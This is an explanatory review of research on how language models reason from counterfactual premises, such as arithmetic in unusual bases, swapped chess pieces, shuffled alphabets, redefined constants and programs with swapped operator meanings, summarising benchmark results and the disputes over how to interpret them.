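# How reliably language models reason inside hypotheticals that contradict what they know

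## What it means to reason inside a hypothetical, and how it is tested

Reasoning inside a hypothetical means working out what follows from a premise that the reasoner supposes but does not believe. Consider the question "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" A reasoner who answers "Italy" has temporarily set aside the fact that Paris is in France, but has kept the unstated fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) calls setting aside the first fact "contextual override" and keeping the second "selective retrieval".

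Selective retrieval is hard because a premise specifies one change, and the reasoner must decide what else would change with it. If Paris were in Italy, its police would presumably be Italian, but the Seine would still run through it. Sometimes the premise is irrelevant to the question. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, someone asks where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada, and the answer is still France.

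This ability matters whenever someone has to reason from a position they do not hold. A person who believes that an empty box is full will act on that belief, so anyone predicting the person's behaviour has to reason from a premise they know to be false. Psychologists call the capacity to attribute such beliefs to others theory of mind. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists it among the areas where language models remain brittle. Similarly, an analyst weighing a policy has to describe a world with a different law or tax, then work out the consequences without reverting to how things are now.

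### Where a model's knowledge sits

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, usually billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. That writing usually places Paris in France, so the trained network will answer "France" when asked where Paris is, without consulting a document. Parametric knowledge is what a model learns this way and stores in its weights.

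The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A premise such as "Paris is in Italy" therefore exists only in the prompt, while the facts stored in the weights stay the same. The network computes each next word from the prompt and the weights together, with no separate place to hold suppositions.

A model can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The instruction "Let's think step by step" is often enough to produce one. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. In a hypothetical where Paris is in Italy, a model can write down that premise and the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then use both to reach its conclusion. Writing out steps also lets a model do longer calculations, and good tests try to separate this benefit from the first.

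### A task as a function of a world

The most influential formal account is from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which treats a task as a function f_w: X → Y that maps an input x to an output y under a world w. The world is the set of conditions assumed in the task, such as the number base in addition or the starting positions of the pieces in chess.

The sum 57 + 48 is 105 in base 10. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten. Seven plus eight is fifteen, or one nine and six, so the last digit is 6 and 1 is carried. Five plus four plus the carried 1 is ten, or one nine and one, so the answer is 116. The input and the procedure are the same in both cases, but the correct output differs because w has changed.

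Wu and colleagues call the conditions behind most examples in ordinary text the default world, and a variation on them a counterfactual world. The variation need not be exotic. Base 9 is a perfectly familiar idea to mathematicians, and one of the chess tests swaps the starting squares of knights and bishops, an arrangement that players of the variant Chess 960 already meet. A prompt describes the task, the input and the world, and the tester compares the model's most probable output with the correct one. The quantity of interest is then a subtraction:

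default-counterfactual gap = accuracy under w_default − accuracy under w_counterfactual

A model that has learned addition as a general procedure should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, so a worse score in base 9 suggests that it has learned a procedure specific to base 10. Across eleven tasks, GPT-4 and three other models from early 2023 did consistently worse in the changed worlds, though usually better than chance. Wu and colleagues say this gap shows overfitting to the default world only if the task is about equally hard in both worlds, and much of the later argument over these tests concerns that condition.

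### The comprehension check

A model might also fail in base 9 because it didn't register the instruction to use it. It would then give correct base-10 sums, and we couldn't tell from them whether it could add in base 9 if it understood the instruction. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues pair each task with a comprehension check, which is a much easier function g_w evaluated under the same description of the world, on an input for which the two worlds give different outputs. For base 9, the check asks for the next whole number. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10, so the answer shows which base the model is using. In a drawing task where the model writes code for an upside-down house, the check asks it to add a line at the top of the canvas. If the line appears at the bottom, the model has registered the instruction to flip the picture.

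A model that scores high on the check but low on the task can apply the premise in a simple case, but in a longer one it either loses the premise or makes a mistake in its reasoning. Low scores on both are ambiguous. The checks are also rough, and Wu and colleagues concede that they chose them by intuition. One check requires the model to run a short program in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. A model could just as easily fail because it is bad at running programs as because it misunderstood the premise.

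Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner check for a related task in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models formal rules for a small programming language, and some versions of the rules changed the meaning of symbols such as "+". The models first had to match each rule to its description in plain English, by multiple choice, and most scored nearly perfectly. The same models did much worse when they then had to work out what whole programs would do, and trouble reading the rules can hardly explain the drop.

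### Four kinds of error

In the simplest failure, *ignoring the premise*, the model answers "France" to the Paris question or 105 to the base-9 sum. Yamin and colleagues call this "context-ignoring". Song and colleagues relate such errors to what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation calls for another one.

*Applying the premise too widely* is the opposite failure. Told to suppose that New York is in Canada, the model also puts the Eiffel Tower in Canada. Yamin and colleagues call this "context-overfitting". It is easy to miss because a model that simply repeats the country named in the premise will always answer the Paris question correctly. Only a question that the premise doesn't affect reveals the failure.

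*Leakage* occurs when a fact from the default world enters an answer about the counterfactual one. It can be total, when a model ignores the premise, or partial. For example, a model adding 57 + 48 in base 9 may handle the last column correctly, then slip into base 10 for the next, writing ten as "10" and arriving at 106. In longer, open-ended answers, leakage happens gradually. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions, including what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, and had another model grade the answers. Among answers that scored below 60 out of 100, the grader found "premise drift", a departure from the supposed conditions, in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common than premise drift, at 49.3% and 60.6%.

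*Ordinary slips* are mistakes that the premise itself doesn't cause. The changed task may be longer or more awkward than the familiar one, and longer tasks produce more mistakes. A model that works in base 9 throughout but forgets the carry in 57 + 48 gets 106, which is also the answer that partial leakage gives, so the final answer alone isn't enough to identify the error.

### Why the gap alone is not enough

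Suppose a model scores 95% in the default world and 65% in the counterfactual one. The 30-point drop could come entirely from default-world answers, entirely from scattered miscalculations, or from a mixture of the two. A small gap is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues point out that some changes allow a shortcut. If a logic problem about dogs is rewritten to be about headphones, a model can replace the headphones with dogs, solve the sensible version and translate the result back, without reasoning from the odd premise. A weak model may also show a small gap because it does badly in both worlds.

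The most direct remedy is to match difficulty. For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues chose bases on both sides of 10, since base 11 needs an extra digit and base 9 tends to produce longer sums. They doubt that an exact match is always possible, because difficulty depends on the solver's method. For example, someone who knows a melody as a pattern of intervals can name its seventh note equally easily in any key, while someone who knows it in C has to find the note in C and then transpose it.

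Researchers disagree about whether GPT models' errors on letter puzzles show a failure of reasoning. The puzzles give a change to one string of letters and ask for a matching change to another, and critics had found that the models do much worse when the alphabet is shuffled. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, a known weakness of these models. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to find those positions. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then added comprehension checks on which letter comes next or before. The models generally passed these checks but still lost accuracy on the puzzles, while people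 held steady on the simplest ones. The two findings are compatible, because a model can know which letter follows another and still miscount over several letters, and a task that is no harder for people may well be harder for a model. Webb and colleagues did establish that a large gap can arise, at least in good part, from a subsidiary skill such as counting.

The most closely matched test so far is *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026). It takes 100 Wikipedia introductions with twelve questions each and replaces the people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones, under rules that keep totals adding up and events in order. All nine models tested lost accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, by between 6.5 and 8.1 points on average. Because a wholly invented document contradicts nothing the models know, this loss measures the effect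 of unfamiliarity rather than conflict. When only some of the names and numbers were replaced, accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered beyond it. That pattern suggests that attaching real names to false facts lowers accuracy separately from unfamiliarity.

Novel symbols offer another way to separate conflict from unfamiliarity. Thimmaiah and colleagues make "+" mean subtraction in one version of their test. In another, they write addition with a character from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly any model will have seen in a program. Both versions force the model to rely on the supplied rules, but only the swapped "+" has an old meaning that can interfere. Under one of the two rule notations, the reasoning model QwQ 32B predicted the outcome of 98% of short programs with ordinary symbols, 86% with novel ones and 7% with swapped ones. Unfamiliarity cannot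 explain such a large difference between novel and swapped symbols. Novel symbols are an imperfect control, though, because strange characters evidently bring difficulties of their own. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), they hurt performance more than swapped symbols did, with median losses of 32 and 19 points respectively on programs written by people. The comparison is therefore most informative when swapped symbols still hurt performance more than novel ones.

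Testers can also count how many wrong answers would have been right in the default world. *CounterCount* (2026) did this for models that take images as input, using pictures altered so that some feature appears an unusual number of times. The usual number made up 77% of the errors, whereas plain miscounting would have produced many different numbers. By contrast, Tighidet and colleagues found that on reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of each model's errors reproduced the real-world answer, so copying from memory explains almost none of the gap they found. This method misses partial leakage, as the answer 106 shows. It is also useless for yes-or-no questions where the answer differs between the two worlds, since every wrong answer is the default one.

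Chain of thought can raise accuracy while widening the gap between real and invented documents. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of the small open model OLMo 3, one of them trained to write out its reasoning. That version scored 15.0 points higher than the other on the real documents and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, so it reasoned better in both settings but depended slightly more on familiar material.

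### Supposing, being told and being trained

A false statement can reach a model in three ways, and what counts as a good answer depends on which. One way is a supposition, which the model should use only temporarily. If a question supposes that Paris is in Italy, the model should answer from that premise and then go back to placing Paris in France. Refusing to entertain the premise is a mistake.

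A document that states that Paris is in Italy makes a claim about the actual world. When such a claim contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, this is called a knowledge conflict, and the model should follow the text only if its source is more reliable than the model's memory. If asked which country Paris is in, the model may therefore do better to answer "France", although that answer would be wrong if the prompt had asked it to suppose that Paris is in Italy. Some methods make models follow whatever the prompt contains. Yamin and colleagues warn that these methods may work poorly for hypotheticals, because reasoning inside a hypothetical still requires most of the model's stored knowledge.

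Developers can also train the false statement into the model's weights, a practice known as belief editing. The prompt then need not mention the statement, and the change persists across conversations. The edit succeeds if the model treats the statement as true even when nobody has asked it to suppose anything. This differs from training on hypotheticals, in which the model practises reasoning from many premises but should not come to believe any of them.

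## Arithmetic and symbol puzzles under changed rules

Changing the number base is a convenient way to test hypothetical reasoning, because one sentence states the whole change and every answer is either right or wrong. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 is 100. Seven plus two is nine, which gives a 0 and a carried 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is nine again, which gives another 0 and a final 1.

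A model that ignores the base-9 premise and adds 27 + 62 in base 10 answers 89. This leak is easy to spot because base 9 has no digit 9. A model that slips into base 10 only in the second column answers 90. Another partial leak gives 108, if the model adds in base 10 and then converts 89 to base 9. Some leaked answers are harder to spot because they contain only valid base-9 digits, such as 105 for 57 + 48.

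### Eleven tasks from 2023

Wu and colleagues tested four leading models from early 2023 on two-digit addition, with 1,000 problems in each of five number bases. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. They also built ten more tasks that compared performance under usual and changed rules. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent, with a range where a task had several versions of the change. GPT-4 reasoned step by step on every task except writing programs.

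| Task | Changed condition | Default | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 |
| Predicting what a program outputs | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Writing programs | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
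| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Drawing objects with code | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Retuned strings | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 |

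GPT-4 had usually understood the change, scoring between 87% and 100% on the comprehension checks when it worked step by step. Chess shows this most clearly. GPT-4 named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly every time, yet it judged the legality of four-move openings with only 53.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Swapping the pieces leaves the rules the same and requires no extra step, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. GPT-4 had probably learned more about ordinary openings than about working out where a piece can move.

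The other three models could barely add in base 9. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% in base 10 to 9.8% in base 9, Claude's from 98.7% to 0.9%, and PaLM 2's from 82.2% to 0.6%. Claude and PaLM 2 passed only about half of the base-9 comprehension checks, so they may have misinterpreted base 9 itself. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-3.5 in base 8, where it passed 96.5% of the checks but got only 12.6% of the sums right.

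Some of the changed tasks are probably harder. Under the inverted SET rule, the solver must treat one attribute of the cards differently from the other three, which gives anyone more to keep track of. In other tasks, the choice of test items affects the size of the gap. The program-writing scores in the table come from 53 problems whose standard solutions fail when list positions are numbered from 1. Across all 164 problems, many of which don't depend on list positions, GPT-4 fell only from 87.4% to 68.2%.

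When GPT-4 was told to turn the object it was drawing, it often didn't, and it also drew less well. Human judges accepted a picture of an object with a natural way up, such as a house, only if GPT-4 had turned it as instructed, and accuracy on these objects fell from 93.1% to between 21.3% and 44.0%. For objects with no natural way up, the judges ignored orientation, and accuracy still fell from 76.2% to between 58.0% and 69.8%.

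### What made the gap larger or smaller

In the arithmetic task, Wu and colleagues could vary one thing at a time. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent, again with step-by-step reasoning. For the last two columns, the prompt also included worked examples in the relevant base.

| Base | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 2 digits, 1 example | 2 digits, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
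| 8 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 24.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 14.6 | 48.1 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 25.7 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 33.2 | 9.1 | 49.1 | 88.7 |

Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while bases 9 and 11 are rare. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, all four did better in the two common bases. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Familiarity explains this order well. Intrinsic difficulty can't easily explain it, because base 16 needs six extra digits and base 11 needs only one, and closeness to base 10 can't either, because bases 9 and 11 are the closest. The pattern is weaker with step-by-step reasoning, which lowered GPT-4's score in base 8 to barely above its score in base 11.

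Accuracy fell with longer numbers in every base, but least in base 10. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, since the length of a sum shouldn't matter to a model that has stored the answer. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 can hardly have memorised the sum of each. It more likely had a well-practised procedure for adding columns in base 10 and an unreliable one in other bases. In base 9, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 14.6%, which is about what we would expect if each column carried the same risk of error, because doubling the number of columns squares the chance of getting them all right, and 0.386 squared is 0.149.

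Sixteen worked examples cut GPT-4's gap between bases 10 and 9 from 59.6 points to 11.5. The examples didn't alter its weights, so most of the original gap came from a failure to use abilities it already had. The improvement was levelling off by sixteen examples, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more would close the gap. A single example, however, made GPT-4 much worse in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because these two bases use letters as digits.

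Models and problems that did well in the default world also tended to do well in the changed one. In SET, for example, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 100% to 24% under the normal rules when it had to find two missing cards instead of one, and from 61% to 6% under the inverted rule. A conventional test score therefore still helps predict performance under changed rules, though it overestimates it. The compass task is an exception. GPT-4 had the best score with ordinary directions but averaged 25.5% across the six changed versions, while PaLM 2 scored 84% with ordinary directions and averaged 66% across the changed versions. PaLM 2 even did better with north and south swapped than with the normal arrangement. Some plotting software inverts the vertical axis, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the training text contained enough examples of this to make the swap familiar.

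### Shuffled alphabets and the counting objection

Letter-string puzzles became the main subject of the dispute over whether gaps like these show a lack of general reasoning. Suppose *f g h i* changes to *f g h j*. What should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because they see that the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Now suppose that *e* and *m* have traded places in the alphabet. The letter after *l* is then *e*, so the correct answer is *i j k e*, and *i j k m* is a leak from the ordinary alphabet.

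Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such puzzles about as well as people when they used the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 did poorly with a made-up alphabet and larger steps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, wrote 420 puzzles for each amount of shuffling, and added 40 puzzles in alphabets made of symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well however much the alphabet changed, but the models became less accurate when letters moved and even less accurate when symbols replaced them.

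Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models lack the generality of human analogy-making. Webb and colleagues instead attribute the failures to difficulty with counting, noting that GPT-4 scored about as well as people when it could use code to look up letter positions. In that run, GPT-4 also explained the rule correctly in most of the puzzles it solved. Of its mistakes, 46% followed some other valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

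That result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in a shuffled alphabet, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the runs with and without code differed in other ways too. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code, but with code it usually reasoned at length first, so the improvement could have come from the reasoning. The runs with code also covered far fewer puzzles, 120 against 600.

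The counting explanation also fits some puzzles better than others. Some only require replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, and GPT-4 scored at least 99% when Lewis and Mitchell asked for the next letter in their comprehension checks. Any difficulty with those puzzles must come from noticing the step in one string and applying it to another while the ordinary alphabet interferes. Lewis and Mitchell's comparison of models with people also has a weakness, because the prompt made the models begin their answers immediately, while people could think first.

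Children are a useful comparison because they are not especially good at counting through lists either. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on simple puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented row of symbols. According to the 2026 version of the paper, children and adults easily carried the rules over to the unfamiliar alphabets, but the models did not. This makes it harder to say that the changed puzzles are simply more difficult, though it doesn't refute the counting explanation.

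Lewis and Mitchell are right that these models were less robust than people, whatever the cause. But as Webb and colleagues argue, the drop doesn't show that the models can't reason by analogy, because a model that succeeds once it can reason at length and look up positions already had that ability.

### Redefining pi

Redefinition questions avoid much of this dispute because they require almost no calculation. If a prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, the correct answer is 4, but a model that uses the usual value outputs 3. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) describes another question, which redefines "5+15" as a piece of text instead of a sum, so that its first digit is 5 rather than the 2 in 20.

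These questions come from Redefine, a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the result to a "strong prior": the usual meaning of a symbol is so common in the training text that the model fails to set it aside. A larger model has learned that meaning more thoroughly, which helps it on almost all other tasks.

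The trend didn't hold for every later model. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that accuracy on some of the contest's tasks fell as models grew, then rose again in still larger ones. Chain of thought also generally helped models with at least 8 billion parameters. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examined how long models reason rather than their size. On Redefine, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about equally well however long they reasoned, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did better when it reasoned for longer, so more reasoning did not make these models more likely to revert to the usual meaning.

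Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended the idea to physical constants and units of measure. For example, a question might redefine a minute as 100 seconds and ask how many seconds are in an hour. To reach 6,000 instead of 3,600, the solver has to apply the new definition while still using the fact that an hour has 60 minutes. Larger models again did worse, and were more often confident in wrong answers. Changing the prompt and the answer format affected the results, but models still fell back on memorised values. This is consistent with the results for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, because making a model bigger is different from giving it a longer chain of thought. Together the findings suggest that increasing model size alone does not reliably prevent leakage.

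### Base 7 and reasoning models

Reasoning models have partly overcome the difficulty of arithmetic under changed rules. By 2024, some models no longer had trouble with simple puzzles in unusual bases. In one experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved every number puzzle, whatever its base.

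Models still perform differently in different bases on longer calculations. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10, with 50 problems for each combination. The prompt for base-7 addition included an explanation of when to carry. Each model attempted each problem 32 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

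By that generous standard, all eight models solved every base-10 addition problem at every length. In base-7 multiplication, they left an average of 40% of the problems unsolved. Performance could drop sharply as the numbers got longer. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed on 6% of three-digit problems and 74% of four-digit ones. Repeated attempts greatly helped some models. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 14% of six-digit problems on its first attempt and 84% within 32, so it could do most of these multiplications but usually made a mistake on any one attempt.

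The contrast between 0% and 40% overstates the effect of the base, because multiplication is harder than addition in any base. Comparing multiplication in both bases is fairer, and a larger share of problems went unsolved in base 7 than in base 10, so the base does matter. Someone equally used to both bases should find base 7 slightly easier, because its times table is shorter and a number with the same number of digits is smaller.

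Some of the failures were probably unfinished answers, because Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt at 10,240 tokens (word fragments). Attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, compared with 2,702 for base-10 addition. In at least one of the 320 combinations of model, base, operation and length, the average equalled the limit, so every attempt must have reached it. A model that hasn't memorized the base-7 times table has to work out each product or convert the numbers to base 10 and back, and either method uses extra tokens.

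GPT-OSS-120B's failures in base-7 multiplication did not rise steadily with problem length. The irregularity was among the short problems, which should be easiest. Liu and colleagues do not explain this. The model may treat short problems as too easy to need careful work and answer them from memory. For example, three times four is 15 in base 7, but a model answering from memory would say 12. Checking whether the wrong answers are the correct base-10 products would show whether this happened.

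No published test appears to have given such sums to the strongest models of 2026. The closest is Wang and colleagues' set of open-ended what-if questions, on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and second but still fell well short of full marks. Frontier models now prove research-level theorems, so a low base-7 score doesn't show that language models can't calculate. Even the small models that failed at base-7 multiplication could add ten-digit numbers in base 10. The gaps measure the extra mistakes and longer working that unfamiliar conditions cause.

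Part of that drop in accuracy may come from how networks represent numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained on six-digit addition in different bases. A simple classifier could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from the internal state of the base-10 model, and after division by 3, 5 or 15 from that of the base-15 model. A model trained almost entirely on base-10 text may therefore not have learned features for the remainders that base 7 or base 9 requires. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 added better in base 16 than in base 9, even though the classifier did no better than guessing on the base-16 model. The classifier apparently failed there because 16 doesn't split into smaller factors that share no divisor greater than 1.

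## Running programs whose operators have swapped meanings

Running a program under a changed premise is a harder test than doing a sum in base 9, because most lines use the results of earlier ones and one mistake can make everything after it wrong. A tester can also state the premise completely by writing down the programming language's semantics, the rules that define what each symbol does, and changing only some of them. Wu and colleagues' Python test changed one convention, the number at which list positions start. PLSemanticsBench, which Thimmaiah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, changes the meanings of twelve operators at once.

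The programs are in C*, a cut-down version of C with whole numbers, conditions and loops. The prompt contains the rules and a program, with instructions to use only those rules and assume they are correct. In the main task, the model must give the final value of every variable, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

Each program comes in three versions. Under the standard rules, every symbol has its usual meaning. Under the swapped rules, operators trade meanings in pairs: "+" with "-", "*" with "/", "<" with ">", "<=" with ">=", "==" with "!=", and "and" with "or". In the third version, characters from the Caucasian Albanian script replace keywords such as "if" and "while" as well as all the operators.

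### One program, three versions

Here is a short example:

```
x = 8;
y = x + 2;
if (y > x) { y = y * 2; } else { y = y - 1; }
```

The table follows it line by line. In the last column, ordinary shapes stand in for the Caucasian Albanian characters.

| Line | Standard rules | Swapped rules | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x = 8` | x becomes 8 | x becomes 8 | `x ▲ 8`: x becomes 8 |
| `y = x + 2` | 8 plus 2, so y becomes 10 | 8 minus 2, so y becomes 6 | `y ▲ x ★ 2`: y becomes 10 |
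| `y > x` | Is 10 greater than 8? Yes | Is 6 less than 8? Yes | `y ◆ x`: yes |
| `y = y * 2` | 10 times 2, so y becomes 20 | 6 divided by 2, so y becomes 3 | `y ▲ y ● 2`: y becomes 20 |

The correct final value of y is 20 under the standard rules, 3 under the swapped rules and 20 with unknown symbols. A model that ignores the swap throughout will answer 20. If it misses the swap only on the last line, it will multiply 6 by 2 and answer 12. If it misses the swap only at the comparison, it will find that 6 is not greater than 8, take the "else" branch, correctly read "-" as addition and answer 7.

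Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two systems. Small-step semantics, or S, has 78 rules that each cover one tiny action. Adding two numbers, for example, takes one rule for working out the left side, another for the right side and a third for the addition itself. K, named after a software framework for defining programming languages, has only 36 rules, including a single rule for addition.

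### Separating conflict from novelty

Both changed versions are new to the model, but only the swapped one contradicts what it knows. Two subtractions therefore give a rough estimate of each effect:

cost of novelty = accuracy under standard rules − accuracy with unknown symbols

cost of conflict = accuracy with unknown symbols − accuracy under swapped rules

GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 99% under the standard K rules, 94% with unknown symbols and 79% under the swapped rules. Novelty lowered its score by about 5 points and conflict by a further 15. This probably underestimates the effect of conflict, because the unknown symbols replace more of the program than the swap changes and so make it less familiar.

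The standard version of the task can't show whether a model is using the rules in the prompt. Without the rules, GPT-5-mini still solved every human-written program and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93%, using their knowledge of ordinary programming.

The multiple-choice check on reading the rules was demanding because most of the wrong options came from closely related rules, so a model could not succeed just by noticing which option mentioned addition. All the models scored nearly perfectly except GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored about 80% to 90% when choosing among the S rules, mainly because they confused neighbouring rules.

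### Scores on short and long programs

The table shows the percentage of 162 human-written programs for which each model got every final value right. These programs are adapted from solutions to coding exercises and have a median length of 19 lines. GPT-4o-mini wrote out its reasoning because it was prompted to, and the other five are reasoning models.

| Model | K, standard | K, swapped | K, unknown | S, standard | S, swapped | S, unknown |
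|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Five of the six models did worse with swapped operators than with unknown symbols under both rule systems. GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 2% of the time with swapped operators, compared with 38% with unknown symbols. The 38% is less certain, because Thimmaiah and colleagues report 18.1% for the same combination in a separate experiment, but both figures are far above 2%. That experiment also tested whether unknown symbols hurt accuracy only because each one is split into several tokens. Replacing them with single-token symbols didn't help.

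Chain of thought helped GPT-4o-mini run programs with standard or unknown operators, but not programs with swapped ones. When it answered immediately under the K rules, it scored 26% in the standard version, 6% in the swapped version and 8% with unknown symbols. When it wrote out its reasoning, the standard score rose to 78% and the unknown-symbol score to 38%, while the swapped score fell to 2%. Step-by-step work probably prevents slips in calculation but doesn't correct a misreading of "+", so a model that treats "+" as addition at every step will reach the wrong answer more reliably.

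Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will follow the swap either. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained this way scored 88% under the standard K rules and 2% under the swapped ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with swapped operators as with unknown symbols under the K rules, and nearly as well under the S rules. Conflict with the operators' usual meanings had almost no measurable effect on its accuracy on short programs, so the failure is not inherent to language models.

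Changing the operators lowered accuracy again on longer programs. One set has 165 programs that a language model translated from C++, with a median length of 106 lines. Under the K rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on them in the standard version, 85% with swapped operators and 91% with unknown symbols. Another 165 programs came from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs, and have a median length of 794 lines. On those, Gemini scored 69% in the standard version, 26% with swapped operators and 49% with unknown symbols.

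The number of steps can't explain the difference between the two sets, because a typical translated program runs for 180 steps and a typical random one for 190. Gemini could usually apply the swapped meanings for that many steps when the code resembled something a person would write. The random programs have deeply nested loops and long, pointless expressions, and Gemini made many mistakes on them even with ordinary operators.

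All-or-nothing scoring also makes the results on long programs hard to interpret, since a program with many variables offers many chances to fail. Scores for individual variables are easier to interpret. On the random programs, Gemini got 94% of the final values right under the standard K rules, 85% with unknown symbols and 53% with swapped operators. By this measure, novelty lowered accuracy by 9 points and conflict lowered it by another 32.

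In the hardest task, models had to list every rule they applied and the value of every variable after each step. Only four of the eleven models ever produced a completely correct list. Gemini did so for 25% of the human-written programs under the K rules in each of the three versions. The difficulty was evidently in keeping a long record without an error rather than in accepting the premise.

The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored near the maximum on the short programs. The long random programs would be a better test of current models.

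### Why QwQ 32B depended on the rule system

QwQ 32B got 71% of the human-written programs with swapped operators right under the K rules, but only 7% under the S rules. The scores barely changed over three runs, so chance variation can't explain the gap. The translated programs showed the same pattern, with scores of 31% and 4%. The model did well under the S rules with standard operators and with unknown symbols, so it had no general difficulty with those rules.

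Thimmaiah and colleagues give no reason, but the notation may explain it. In the examples in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, an S rule for arithmetic uses the same signs both for the expression in the program, such as "v1 + v2", and for the calculation to perform, which under the swap is "v3 = v1 − v2". The minus sign in the calculation has its ordinary meaning, even though in the program it now means addition. The K rules avoid this ambiguity by marking the calculation with a separate label, such as "+Int" for ordinary addition of whole numbers.

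A model reading the S rules might therefore apply the swap twice, converting "+" to "−" and then back to "+", and end up adding. Its answer would match that of a model that had ignored the premise, but for a different reason.

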